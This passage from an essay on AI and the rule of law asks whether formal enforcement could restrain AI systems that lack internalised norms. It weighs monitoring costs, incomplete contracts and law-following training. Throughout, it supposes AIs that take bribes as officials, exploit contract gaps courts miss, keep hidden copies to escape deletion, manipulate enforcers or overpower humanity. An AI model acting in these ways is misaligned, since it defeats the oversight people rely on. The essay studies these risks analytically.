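His figure of zero is a prediction about systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning. He doesn't take a side on whether more powerful language models would keep the norms they learned from people. Current models are somewhere in between, since they stayed within bounds in most of AISI's test runs, for whatever reason.

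The jobs AI systems do also matter. A country could have a billion callous AI workers and still have honest human judges. It would be in much more trouble if such systems replaced the judges, because a chain of officials stops deterring anyone once too many of them take bribes.

Law without the baseline could be impossible or only expensive, depending on how much work it takes to watch officials. Suppose that watching an official takes a tenth as much work as doing his job, and that every watcher must be watched at the same ratio. The total is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + ..., or about 1.11 times the original work, which a government could easily fund. If watching takes half as much work as the job, the total is twice the original work. If it takes as much work as the job itself, the total has no limit, and no budget would be large enough.

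Some work is easy to check. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof much faster than anyone can find one, and developers can record everything an AI official writes, which few human officials would tolerate. But it is hard to check some judgments, such as whether a witness is lying. Byrnes gives the example of Polymarket, a betting site whose software handles the money well but runs into trouble when somebody has to decide what happened in the world.

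So his argument shows that law would cost far more without the baseline and would probably fail where checking a decision is as hard as making it. It doesn't show that law would fail everywhere, at least against AI systems no cleverer than their enforcers. But failure in a few places could be disastrous if one of them was the army.

### What contracts leave out

Even honest enforcers need to know what the rules require. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI's goal to an employment contract. Economists have long known that no contract can cover every situation, because the parties can't foresee them all and some things are too hard to describe or prove.

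Suppose a firm pays a worker for every box he carries across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. His contract doesn't mention vases, but he walks around it. He knows the firm wouldn't want it broken, and if he did break it, a court would probably rule that carrying boxes carefully was part of the job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over if that was quicker. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to learn and apply the norms that people use to fill gaps in contracts.

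This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's ordinary contracts. An AI that promised a vaccine might deliver one that met every written term but had a side effect nobody thought to exclude. A court could still hold the AI liable by asking what a reasonable person would have understood the contract to mean. But the AI would then have an incentive to look for gaps that no court was likely to notice.

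### Training AI systems to obey the law

Developers could train AI systems to refuse to break the law even when nobody would find out, instead of relying on punishment. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this, especially for AI agents that replace government staff who might have refused an illegal order.

The idea combines some of what Hanson and Byrnes each want. Outsiders could test whether a system follows the law more easily than whether it is kind, because law is public and lawyers have spent centuries working out how it applies to odd cases. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* proposed having systems learn from past cases, which would also teach them how people fill the gaps in contracts.

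But a system that obeys the law when nobody is watching is following a norm for its own sake. The proposal therefore deliberately restores part of the baseline, and it works only if training can produce such a motive. Byrnes made a similar point to Barnett. If we could make AI systems that sincerely don't want to start pandemics or evade taxes, we could presumably make ones that don't want to own property either.

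Law is also a narrower guide than conscience. It permits much cruelty and sometimes requires it, as when the Nazi state ordered Reserve Police Battalion 101 to kill Jews in occupied Poland. If an AI followed only the law, how ethically it acted would depend on who controlled the legislature.

### What formal checks would have to supply

Without any such training, formal enforcement would have to do four jobs that the baseline now does much of for us:

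- **Detect most violations.** Somebody would need records of what AI systems do, and a way to tell which system did it, even if it had copied itself or acted through others.
- **Impose penalties an AI minds.** A fine matters only to a system that wants money, and deletion matters little to one that has a hidden copy or expects deletion anyway.
- **Keep enforcers from selling out.** The authorities would need officials who can't be bribed, threatened or replaced, or a way to check officials that costs much less than doing their work.
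- **Cover what the rules leave out.** Lawmakers would need rules that work even when a clever reader is looking for gaps, or courts that can fill the gaps quickly.

Property rights would help most with penalties, because an AI with savings has something to lose. But suppose it could gain £5 million from a fraud, with a 50 per cent chance of being caught and having to return the money. Only a further loss of more than £5 million would deter it, so if it owned £1 million, confiscating everything would not be enough. A court could also take away its future earnings, as the diamond dealers did by expelling cheats, but that would work only if the AI needed to go on trading.

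These jobs also depend on each other. For example, more detailed rules would give officials more to check.

All of this assumes that the AI systems aren't far more capable than the people and machines enforcing the law. A much more capable system might hide its actions, keep copies where no court could reach them, manipulate officials, and find gaps in the rules faster than anyone could close them. It might also stop needing to trade with people if machines could do everything it wanted done and people were using energy or land it could put to better use. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their argument to AI systems of "moderate power", meaning roughly human level with a wide margin on either side. They accept that a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking.
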